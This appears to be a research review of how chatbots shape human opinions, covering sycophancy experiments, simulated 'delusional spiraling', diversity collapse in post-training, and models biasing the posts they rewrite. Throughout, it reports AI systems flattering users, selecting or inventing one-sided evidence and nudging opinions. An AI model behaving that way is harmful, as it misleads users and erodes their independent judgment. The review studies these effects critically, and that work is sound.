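| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
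| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

The label had a particularly large effect on whether people changed their answers after a disagreement. They changed them 32% of the time when they thought a human's answer came from an AI, compared with 11% when they knew it came from a person.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were noisy, with only 63% of them correct. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced a 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, which is the best strategy for random labels because the more common answer is right 53% of the time. User ratings are noisy too, so a slight preference for agreement might grow similarly, though this experiment didn't test that.

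In a second task, people estimated what percentage of a group of moving dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points pushed people's estimates up by about 2 points on average. In a follow-up where people worked only with this algorithm, their bias rose by about 5 points and grew over time. The average error of people who worked with an accurate algorithm fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had equally large effects.

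The last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked briefly at some of the generated pictures, and then chose again. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

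These results are much better controlled than those from WildChat, and are good evidence that a model can pass an exaggerated bias on to people. But Glickman and Sharot followed the bias only from the first participants to the network and then to new participants. They didn't train another network on the new judgements, so they didn't test whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade. Their data were answers to a task rather than signs that somebody liked a reply, and the systems didn't hold conversations.

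Bias can also grow without diversity falling. If everybody becomes 6 points more likely to see sadness, the average moves, but people may differ from one another as much as before. The questions about faces and dots also had correct answers, which may make people more willing to defer to a machine than they would be on a matter of opinion, such as a rent limit.

Glickman and Sharot left open how long the bias lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes related earlier work by Vicente and Matute, whose participants classified images in a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI. Participants kept making the AI's errors after they stopped using it, even though the errors were noticeable and people could do the task well alone. The newer study found that warning people about AI errors reduced the effect. These findings support the link from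 a biased AI to biased people, but no other team appears to have published a direct replication of Glickman and Sharot's full procedure.

### How to test the loop directly

Qiu and colleagues think companies with their own chatbots are best placed to produce stronger evidence, because they can assign users at random and follow them for a long time. They suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Either method could show whether different replies change people's views. A test of the whole loop would also require retraining the chatbot on the same people's reactions.

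Researchers could test the whole loop by dividing volunteers into 40 groups of 100 and starting every group with the same chatbot. They would retrain the chatbot each month on the group's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in half of the groups, and leave it unchanged in the rest. They would survey opinions and confidence every month, then show everybody the same new evidence at the end and measure how far their views moved. The sample size for comparing diversity would be 40, not 4,000, because everybody in a group shares a model. That makes the experiment expensive, which may be one reason nobody seems to have run it.

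*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) makes a similar comparison for writing style, using 100 simulated authors and ten features of language. Diversity fell even when the shared model never changed, but it fell faster and further when the model kept learning from the authors' latest writing. The more the model adapted to each author separately, the more diversity survived. The final diversity score was 0.171 with full personalisation and 0.057 with none. This is compatible with the small personal echo chambers that Qiu and colleagues expect, since people in separate echo chambers can remain very different from one another.

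## Whether agreeable chatbots entrench individual views

Personalised chatbots may keep people different from one another, but they could also make each person more stubborn. Suppose the tenant's chatbot always takes her side on the rent limit and the landlord's always takes his. Researchers have tested the effects of such agreement by randomly assigning people to an agreeable chatbot or a comparison condition, then comparing their views. These experiments test only the part of the feedback loop in which the model influences the user, because the researchers did not retrain the chatbots on participants' reactions.

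Several teams found that agreeable chatbots made people more extreme or more confident. But in the broadest test of actual decisions, a flattering chatbot brought people of opposite inclinations closer together. Much of this conflict arises because the teams compared the agreeable chatbot with different things.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary model, a second with a version the researchers had told to validate the person's view, and a third with a version told to question it. A control group talked about owning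 cats and dogs. Participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation.

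The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. A flattering chatbot may both validate the user's thinking and supply facts for only one side, so the third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the two separately. People who used the validating version ended up more extreme than those who used the questioning version, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Enjoyment came mainly from the validation.

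People therefore enjoyed the chatbot's praise, but its slanted facts changed their opinions. If the tenant's chatbot calls her view thoughtful, she may give it a thumbs-up and be no surer about rent limits than before. If it lists four studies in favour and none against, she may well become surer. Training on enjoyment might in principle increase praise without making the facts more slanted. In practice both would probably increase, since models trained only for a warmer tone also became more likely to support users' mistaken beliefs.

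Contradicting people might entrench some of them too. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them from a particular political standpoint. The chatbots shifted attitudes overall, but people with more extreme views sometimes seemed to hold them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. The researchers based this observation on reading the conversations and call it exploratory. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, disagreeable chatbots made people's views less extreme and less certain on average, so any such entrenchment is probably limited to a minority.

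### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the poster, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a live chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table compares the group that received sycophantic replies with the other group.

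| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The tone made no significant difference to either rating. The label did not either, even though people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI. People also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group. The sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, which may be part of the reason.

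These effects are much larger than those on political attitudes, but they are differences between users of two chatbots. After the live chat, people rated themselves on average about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right if the chatbot had taken their side and about 4.2 if it had disapproved. People who had used no chatbot might have averaged either figure or anything in between. The gun-control experiment included a control group that talked about pets. Without that group, the researchers might have attributed the whole gap of about five points in extremity to sycophancy, when nearly half of it came from the questioning chatbot making people more moderate.

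Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as quiet approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot, with a second model removing affirming language from its replies. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot.

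This suggests that disapproval produced part of the gap in the earlier experiments. However, the two teams asked different questions, and if people do interpret neutral replies as approval, comparing agreement with neutral replies will understate the effect of agreement.

### Overconfidence in a rational user

People like to hear that they are right and tend to look for evidence that they are, which may help agreeable chatbots entrench their views. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that even a perfectly rational user could become overconfident if she assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample when it has chosen them to fit her guess.

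Suppose someone learns that the numbers 2-4-6 follow a hidden rule. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be broad ("any three even numbers") or narrow ("even numbers going up by two"). Of the 100 sequences that fit the broad rule, 10 also fit the narrow one. She tells a chatbot that she favours the narrow rule, and it replies with 8-10-12.

If the chatbot had picked at random from all the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would have had a 1 in 10 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. By Bayes' rule, her probability for the narrow rule should then rise from 50% to 91%, and to 99% after a second example of the same kind.

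Her arithmetic is right, but the chatbot chose its examples from those that fit her guess, so it would have shown her the same kind of sequence whichever rule was true. The examples therefore contain no information about the rule. If she knew how the chatbot had picked them, her estimate would stay at 50%.

Suppose many people start at 50%, half of them state each rule, and the chatbot gives each person an example that fits the rule they stated. One in ten of those who stated the broad rule will see a sequence that also fits the narrow rule. After one example, 55% of people are 91% sure of the narrow rule, and the other 45% have ruled it out. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds generally in their model. A population that consults such a chatbot learns nothing on average, while each person tends to grow more certain of whatever they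 first said. In the terms of the earlier section on measuring opinion, its members are both entrenched and polarised.

One experiment gave 557 people a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then got a new sequence from GPT-5.1 and guessed again, for three rounds in all.

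| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic about their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule. People who used the ordinary chatbot were statistically equivalent, in both discovery and confidence, to those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses.

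In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Dropouts can't explain the difference in discovery rates, because about 25% of the random group would have found the rule even if all the dropouts had failed.

A bigger limitation is that nobody did the puzzle without a chatbot. In Wason's original version, people working alone mostly tested sequences that fitted their own guess, so using the ordinary chatbot may have been no worse than working alone, even though it was much worse than using an unbiased source of examples. The puzzle was also abstract, took about five minutes and had nothing to do with politics.

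### From a hunch to near certainty

In a longer conversation, the user's growing confidence affects what she says next, which the chatbot then agrees with. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this process for a question with two possible answers, such as whether a vaccine is safe.

The simulated user starts with a 50% belief in each of two views. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. In an impartial reply, it mentions one at random. In a sycophantic reply, it mentions whatever evidence best supports the view she just voiced, even if it has to make that evidence up. The user assumes that every reply is impartial.

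Each reply multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of one side. She becomes more than 99% sure of one side after hearing 12 more replies for it than for the other. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made random false claims also misled users, but less often, because it didn't respond to what they believed.

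Even with complete sycophancy, half of the simulated users became sure of the true answer, only because they happened to lean that way early on. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* therefore overstates the result when it describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed" by the mathematics.

Making the chatbot truthful reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose the user voices the false view and the chatbot may mention only real evidence. A piece picked at random has a 40% chance of supporting her, but the chance that at least one of the chatbot's two pieces does is $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%. The chatbot can therefore mislead her just by choosing which evidence to mention, which fits the finding that one-sided facts made people's political attitudes more extreme.

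Warning the user also helps only partly. A user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic has to work out from the same replies both what is true and how much it is flattering her. She still sometimes becomes sure of the false answer, though less often. Chandra and colleagues point to Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men whose delusions newspapers had reported. Both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral into delusion.

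The simulation shows how such spirals could arise, but we can't infer from it how common they are, because its user has no other source of evidence. A real person might read a newspaper or ask a friend.

### Thirty decisions with a flattering adviser

In most experiments on sycophancy, researchers choose one or two topics where they expect it to do harm. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, instead took 30 tasks from an earlier study by other economists. Each of their 1,510 American participants did ten of the tasks, which included deciding how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, how much money to give to a stranger, and how much tax an imaginary person owed.

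For each task, people first said which choice they were leaning towards. They then either decided straight away or first discussed the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The researchers gave all the chatbots instructions meant to resemble an ordinary consumer product, and told some of them to also help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards.

The ordinary version was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it tended to agree and flatter in all 30 tasks. Yet compared with similar people who hadn't chatted, those leaning towards a higher number chose one 0.11 standard deviations lower, and those leaning towards a lower number chose one 0.10 higher. Without a chatbot, people with opposite leanings ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

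The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, with at least marginal statistical significance in ten. It widened with marginal significance in only one, where people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. The gap narrowed by similar amounts in moral and non-moral tasks, and in tasks with and without a correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 82.3% predicted that people with opposite leanings would move further apart, and only 10% expected them to converge as much as they did. The survey asked about sycophancy just before it asked for predictions, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

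With the more sycophantic version, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and most of the convergence disappeared. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 smaller to 0.04 larger, so any divergence was probably slight. Sycophancy did move people's views apart, as critics feared, but in this experiment it only offset another effect that brought them together.

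The convergence probably came from information the chatbot provided. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary version made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who decided alone. Convergence was also greater in conversations where the chatbot stated more objective facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. It wasn't related to how long people chatted, which is evidence against the idea that they just benefited from more time to think. These comparisons between conversations are correlational, since the researchers didn't assign facts or arguments at random.

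### Whether users want more agreement

If people always preferred the more flattering of two chatbots, a deployer that followed their reactions would keep making its model more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people have this preference. After each chat, participants rated it on five-point scales and said whether they would like the same chatbot for a later task. The researchers acted on that choice for 1% of participants, so they all had some reason to answer honestly.

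People rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Overall, about 65% of people wanted to keep the chatbot they had. The newer GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three measures, by larger margins than these.

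By contrast, other experiments appear to show that people prefer sycophantic chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found that people were 13% more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

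However, the alternatives in those two studies were less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's alternative was an ordinary chatbot. People may like about as much agreement as they already get, as Naveed and Fain's smaller study suggested. Preferences could also depend on the subject. Someone upset about a quarrel may want more reassurance than someone splitting $1,000 between two accounts.

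Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary version in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the stronger version. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

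A feedback loop that made models steadily more agreeable should have produced a rise, so the flat trend is evidence against the simplest version of the loop. The evidence is not conclusive. OpenAI, for one, has trained against sycophancy since 2025, which could have offset pressure from user ratings. The researchers also scored only each model's first reply to a user it knew nothing about, but a chatbot's memory can make it much more agreeable to a particular person.

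### Discounting expected flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that slanted advice may bring people's views closer together because users know roughly how much a chatbot flatters them and allow for it, as people do with a friend who praises everybody's cooking.

Suppose two people are deciding how much of $1,000 to invest in shares. One leans towards $800 and the other towards $200. The chatbot's best estimate for both is $500, but it shifts its advice by $100 towards whatever the user seems to want, so it suggests $600 to the first person and $400 to the second. If both know about the shift, they can correct for it and learn that the estimate is $500. If a new version shifts its advice by $200 and they still correct for only $100, they will conclude that the estimates are $600 and $400. They end up further apart than with the old version, but closer than when they started.

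The example reproduces the experiment's main pattern, in which extra sycophancy weakened convergence without producing divergence. If the account is right, people who know chatbots well should also discount better. In the experiment, people who used AI tools at least weekly did converge more, but frequent users may also trust AI more and so follow its advice more closely, whether or not they discount anything.

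Other evidence counts against the idea that people discount flattery deliberately. In the political experiments, participants viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who discussed their conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot often called it objective, fair or honest. Someone who thinks an adviser is unbiased has no reason to correct for bias. People may discount flattery without realising it, or they may discount it when asking about savings but not when a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel, but the experiments so far can't show which, if either, is true.

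### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion even within a single experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used the more sycophantic chatbot ended up no further apart than people who used no chatbot, but about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than people who used the ordinary one. If the researchers had compared only the two chatbots, as the experiments on personal conflicts did, they might have reported that sycophancy drives people apart. That comparison helps a deployer choose between two versions, but finding out whether chatbots are entrenching people's views across society requires a comparison with no chatbot.

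Whether the chatbot had special instructions also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann write that the political experiments found no effect of standard models. Iyer's account supports this for the first experiment, where the ordinary GPT-4o didn't significantly increase extremity. The general claim is less secure, because neither Iyer nor Hedrih gives a separate result for the ordinary chatbot in the second experiment, GPT-5, and the paper's abstract mentions effects only for the sycophantic and disagreeable versions. Even a deliberately flattering chatbot moved people by less than three points, so an ordinary one could have moved them by one point without the researchers detecting it.

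Ordinary models aren't always harmless either. The unmodified GPT-5.1 did as badly in the number puzzle as the version that confirmed people's guesses, and the sycophantic chatbot in the live discussions of real conflicts endorsed people's behaviour about as often as commercial models do. The puzzle differs from the 30 decisions mainly in what the chatbot could add. A chatbot that explains tax brackets tells the user something she didn't know, even if it also flatters her. In the puzzle, it could only add more examples, and it gave ones that fitted the user's guess.

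Attitudes may respond differently from choices. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid people for good decisions, and probably few participants had a long-standing opinion about how to divide training hours between two hypothetical horses, as one task required. An opinion about abortion or a grievance against a sister is part of how people see themselves, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on such subjects. However, in Naveed and Fain's study, people changed their opinions on public policy about equally often whichever version of the chatbot they used.

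After using the ordinary chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more confident that they had made the best decision, including in tasks with no correct answer. On tasks with a correct answer, some of this added confidence was justified because their accuracy had improved. The chatbot hadn't entrenched participants' original leanings, since they had moved away from them, but it may have made them more attached to the more moderate choices they ended up with.

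Most of these studies involved one sitting, whereas people use chatbots for months, and repetition can matter. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people grew more biased as they saw more of a biased AI's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues provide the best evidence on repeated use of an agreeable chatbot. They followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some used no chatbot, and the rest each had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. They chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

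People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one. Their certainty didn't increase over the three weeks. At the end, they were no less intellectually humble than the neutral group and no more likely to rate themselves above average, although Rathje and colleagues had found an increase in such self-ratings after a single conversation.

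They were, however, slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), and became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. This could eventually affect their opinions too, because friends and relatives are often the people who tell us we are wrong, but three weeks may be too short to see that effect. The chatbot also forgot each conversation before the next, so the study didn't test whether remembering a user's opinions makes a chatbot's later replies more agreeable and creates a feedback loop.

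Averages can also hide rare but serious cases. Chandra and colleagues cite a count of almost 300 people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. If this happened to one user in 10,000, an experiment with 1,500 people would probably include no such cases. Ordinary advice could therefore moderate most people's decisions while a small number of users become dangerously confident in such beliefs.

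### When people converge

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people leaning up and people leaning down, which is not the same as opinion diversity. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, that gap accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in choices. If the spread within each group stayed the same, narrowing the gap by a fifth would reduce the total variance by about 10%. If the chatbot also led people with the same leaning to choose more varied amounts, it might not fall at all.

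Whether a fall in diversity is harmful depends on its cause. If two people estimate a tax bill at $9,000 and $15,000, and a chatbot helps both reach the correct figure of $12,000, nothing useful is lost. The effect is harder to judge when there is no correct answer, as with how much to give to a stranger. If people who meant to give a lot and people who meant to give little both move towards the middle, each may have learned of a consideration they had overlooked, or the chatbot may have drawn both towards an amount its answers tend to favour. Participants' greater confidence is compatible with either explanation. A follow-up study could help distinguish the two by asking people a few weeks later whether they still stood by their choices, and by testing whether chatbots from different companies drew people towards the same amount.

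## Whether shared models make people's expression more alike

If chatbots from different companies give much the same replies, switching between them adds little variety. Agreement signals can make a population's expression more alike only if training on people's preferences narrows what a model says and using that model narrows what its users say. Researchers have tested these two steps separately, with different models and different people.

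### Where a model loses its variety

A chatbot's replies usually vary less than the output of the pretrained model it was built from. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this loss through Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published copies from each stage of training. The researchers generated 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

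To measure diversity, software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Diversity here is 1 minus the average similarity.

Two versions of Olmo 3 went through the same three training stages. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The first stage trained them to imitate example replies. The second used pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The third was reinforcement learning. The table shows how each stage changed diversity, in percentage points of the pretrained model's level.

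| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from preferences | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Think first imitated the reasoning of just two other models, which left its diversity at 38%. Instruct started from a copy of Think at that stage, then imitated replies from a wider range of sources, which brought its diversity back up to 62%. Preference training then lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points but Think's by only 4, because Think's was already low. So preference training can narrow a model, as the earlier calculation about pooled approval predicted, but in Olmo 3 the imitation stage reduced diversity more.

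Another set of models skipped the first two stages and kept 93% of the original diversity on average. But they answered only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the loss of variety was desirable, because a model that stops giving wrong answers will also vary less. To separate this effect from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. Such narrowing accounted for less than 10% of the fall in diversity on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. Nobody can separate the two effects for opinions on the rent limit, because people don't agree on which opinions are wrong.

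Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can also move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Think's score for diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge still preferred Think's stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions about values. But according to a classifier that checks whether texts contradict each other, Think's replies to these prompts still contradicted each other more than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think was expressing a real range of positions or was just inconsistent, and their measures can't show which viewpoints disappeared.

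### How alike different models are

A model's narrow range of replies would matter less if competing models had different ranges. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and reported on 25 of them in detail, with 50 replies from each model to each prompt. For 79% of combinations of model and prompt, the model's replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models to the same prompt were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

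Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the replies, most fell into a large group about rivers or a smaller one about weavers. The researchers suspect that shared training data or text from other models may be responsible, but they studied finished models, so their results don't show how much preference training contributed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures make models look more uniform than they are. The original baseline was the similarity between replies to unrelated prompts, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that. When they compared replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was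 already 0.70 to 0.72.

About 20% to 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in the original study. Replies to the same prompt therefore do seem more alike than the prompt alone requires, though by a factor of two or three, which is far less than the first comparison suggested. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated prompts as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.)

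The critics also examined 2,150 of the original replies about time. Rivers appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, so one metaphor dominated and many others were rare. That is arguably more uniform than two clusters. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested themselves, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither team has a human baseline. The critics started to collect one, but suspected that most of their paid participants had used a language model to write the answers.

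They also found that rewording the request could make the most common idea less frequent. Its share of the replies that software could classify fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective wordings, such as telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the loss of diversity after training, but the only remedy of that kind they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning. A tenant who asks for an unusual argument may well get one, but most people will probably see whatever the model gives first.

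### Writers who share a model

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 freelance writers to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When using a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

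People used the two models about equally. They accepted roughly 70% of the suggestions they requested, and the models wrote about a third of the text. But only InstructGPT made essays by different people significantly more alike, as measured by the overlap between lists summarising each essay's main points.

| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays on the same topic | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
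| Share of main points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

The increase in overlap is small, about 8%, but the model wrote only a third of each essay. The recorded keystrokes showed that the increase came from the model's text. InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled one another more than GPT-3's did, and the points it contributed were more alike across essays. The text that people typed themselves was about as varied as before, at least within a single session.

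InstructGPT was trained to imitate example replies as well as on human feedback, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two, although people often treat it as a test of human feedback. In Olmo 3, the imitation stage removed most of the diversity. Both models in the comparison are also very old by now.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) compared short stories by writers who could get story ideas from a language model with stories by writers who had no help. Readers found the first group's stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But these stories were also more similar to one another than those written without help. The model supplied ideas and people wrote the stories, so the similarity could appear in people's own writing.

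A deployer that learns from ratings can miss a loss of variety across users, because each rating applies to one reply. If a model suggests the same good plot to a thousand people, each may give it a thumbs-up, and none can see that the others received it too. The deployer could record a thousand successes while the stories as a group became less varied.

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves the group worse off. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* includes a mathematical version for writing style. Each writer chooses how far to move from their own style (0) towards the model's (1). Let $b$ be the reward for sounding like the model, $c$ the cost of abandoning one's own style, and $\theta$ the value of standing out. If all writers have the same values, and $b$ is more than twice $\theta$, the choice that suits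 each writer and the choice that would be best for the group are

$$\lambda_{\text{individual}} = \frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{group}} = \frac{b-2\theta}{b-2\theta+c}.$$

With $b = 3$ and $c = \theta = 1$, each writer moves 67% of the way to the language model's style, though everyone would be better off if they all moved only 50%. Writers move too far because a distinctive writer also helps others stand out but gains nothing from doing so. If nobody values standing out, $\theta$ is zero, the two formulas agree, and the convergence is harmless standardisation. The formulas assume that writers' styles differ from the shared one in unrelated directions, and nobody has estimated the parameters from real writers.

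Evidence from image generators suggests the opposite. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* reports that after Stable Diffusion became available, creators who used AI contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't. It counted new ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser measured how alike the stories were. Both could be right, since a few inventive users can add new ideas while typical work grows more similar. People who took up image generators early may also have been more inventive to begin with.

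### When a model edits people's messages

Unlike the studies above, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measured which side people's messages took, before and after a model rewrote them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues gave nine models arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy, and asked for a new or improved post that kept the original voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored the original and the model's version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

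The models shifted posts in consistent directions. Gemma 3, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic in the main test except atheism. The shift appeared even after the researchers excluded rewrites that changed sides, which a user would probably have rejected. More emphatic writing can't easily explain it, since emphasis should push supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Models from different companies had largely similar biases, so competing platforms could nudge people in the same direction.

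The researchers then calculated what would happen if people read one another's edited posts. In their simplest version, the model keeps a share $m$ of each opinion and replaces the rest with its own neutral point. Everybody gives weight $s$ to their original opinion and the remainder to what they read. If people in the network influence one another equally, the long-run shift in average opinion is the average effect of a single edit multiplied by

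$$\frac{1-s}{s+(1-s)(1-m)}.$$

Suppose a town's average opinion of the rent limit is 0.45, slightly against. The model's neutral point is 0.65, $m$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 0.2. One round of editing raises the average expressed opinion by 0.02. The multiplier is 2.9, so the town's average opinion eventually rises by 0.057 to about 0.51, slightly in favour. In simulations on real social networks, with 60% of users letting Gemma edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit.

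If everyone in the example reads everyone else's posts equally, the editing moves the whole town towards "in favour" but leaves the differences between people's private opinions as they would have been without it. It brings only the published posts closer together, by 10%. A researcher who measured diversity from those posts would overestimate how far opinions had converged.

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the rewriting bias but only simulated its effect on opinion. They didn't test whether the edited posts persuaded readers, who might discount a post that sounds machine-written. LinkedIn has also dropped its feature for improving posts, a leading example of such rewriting.

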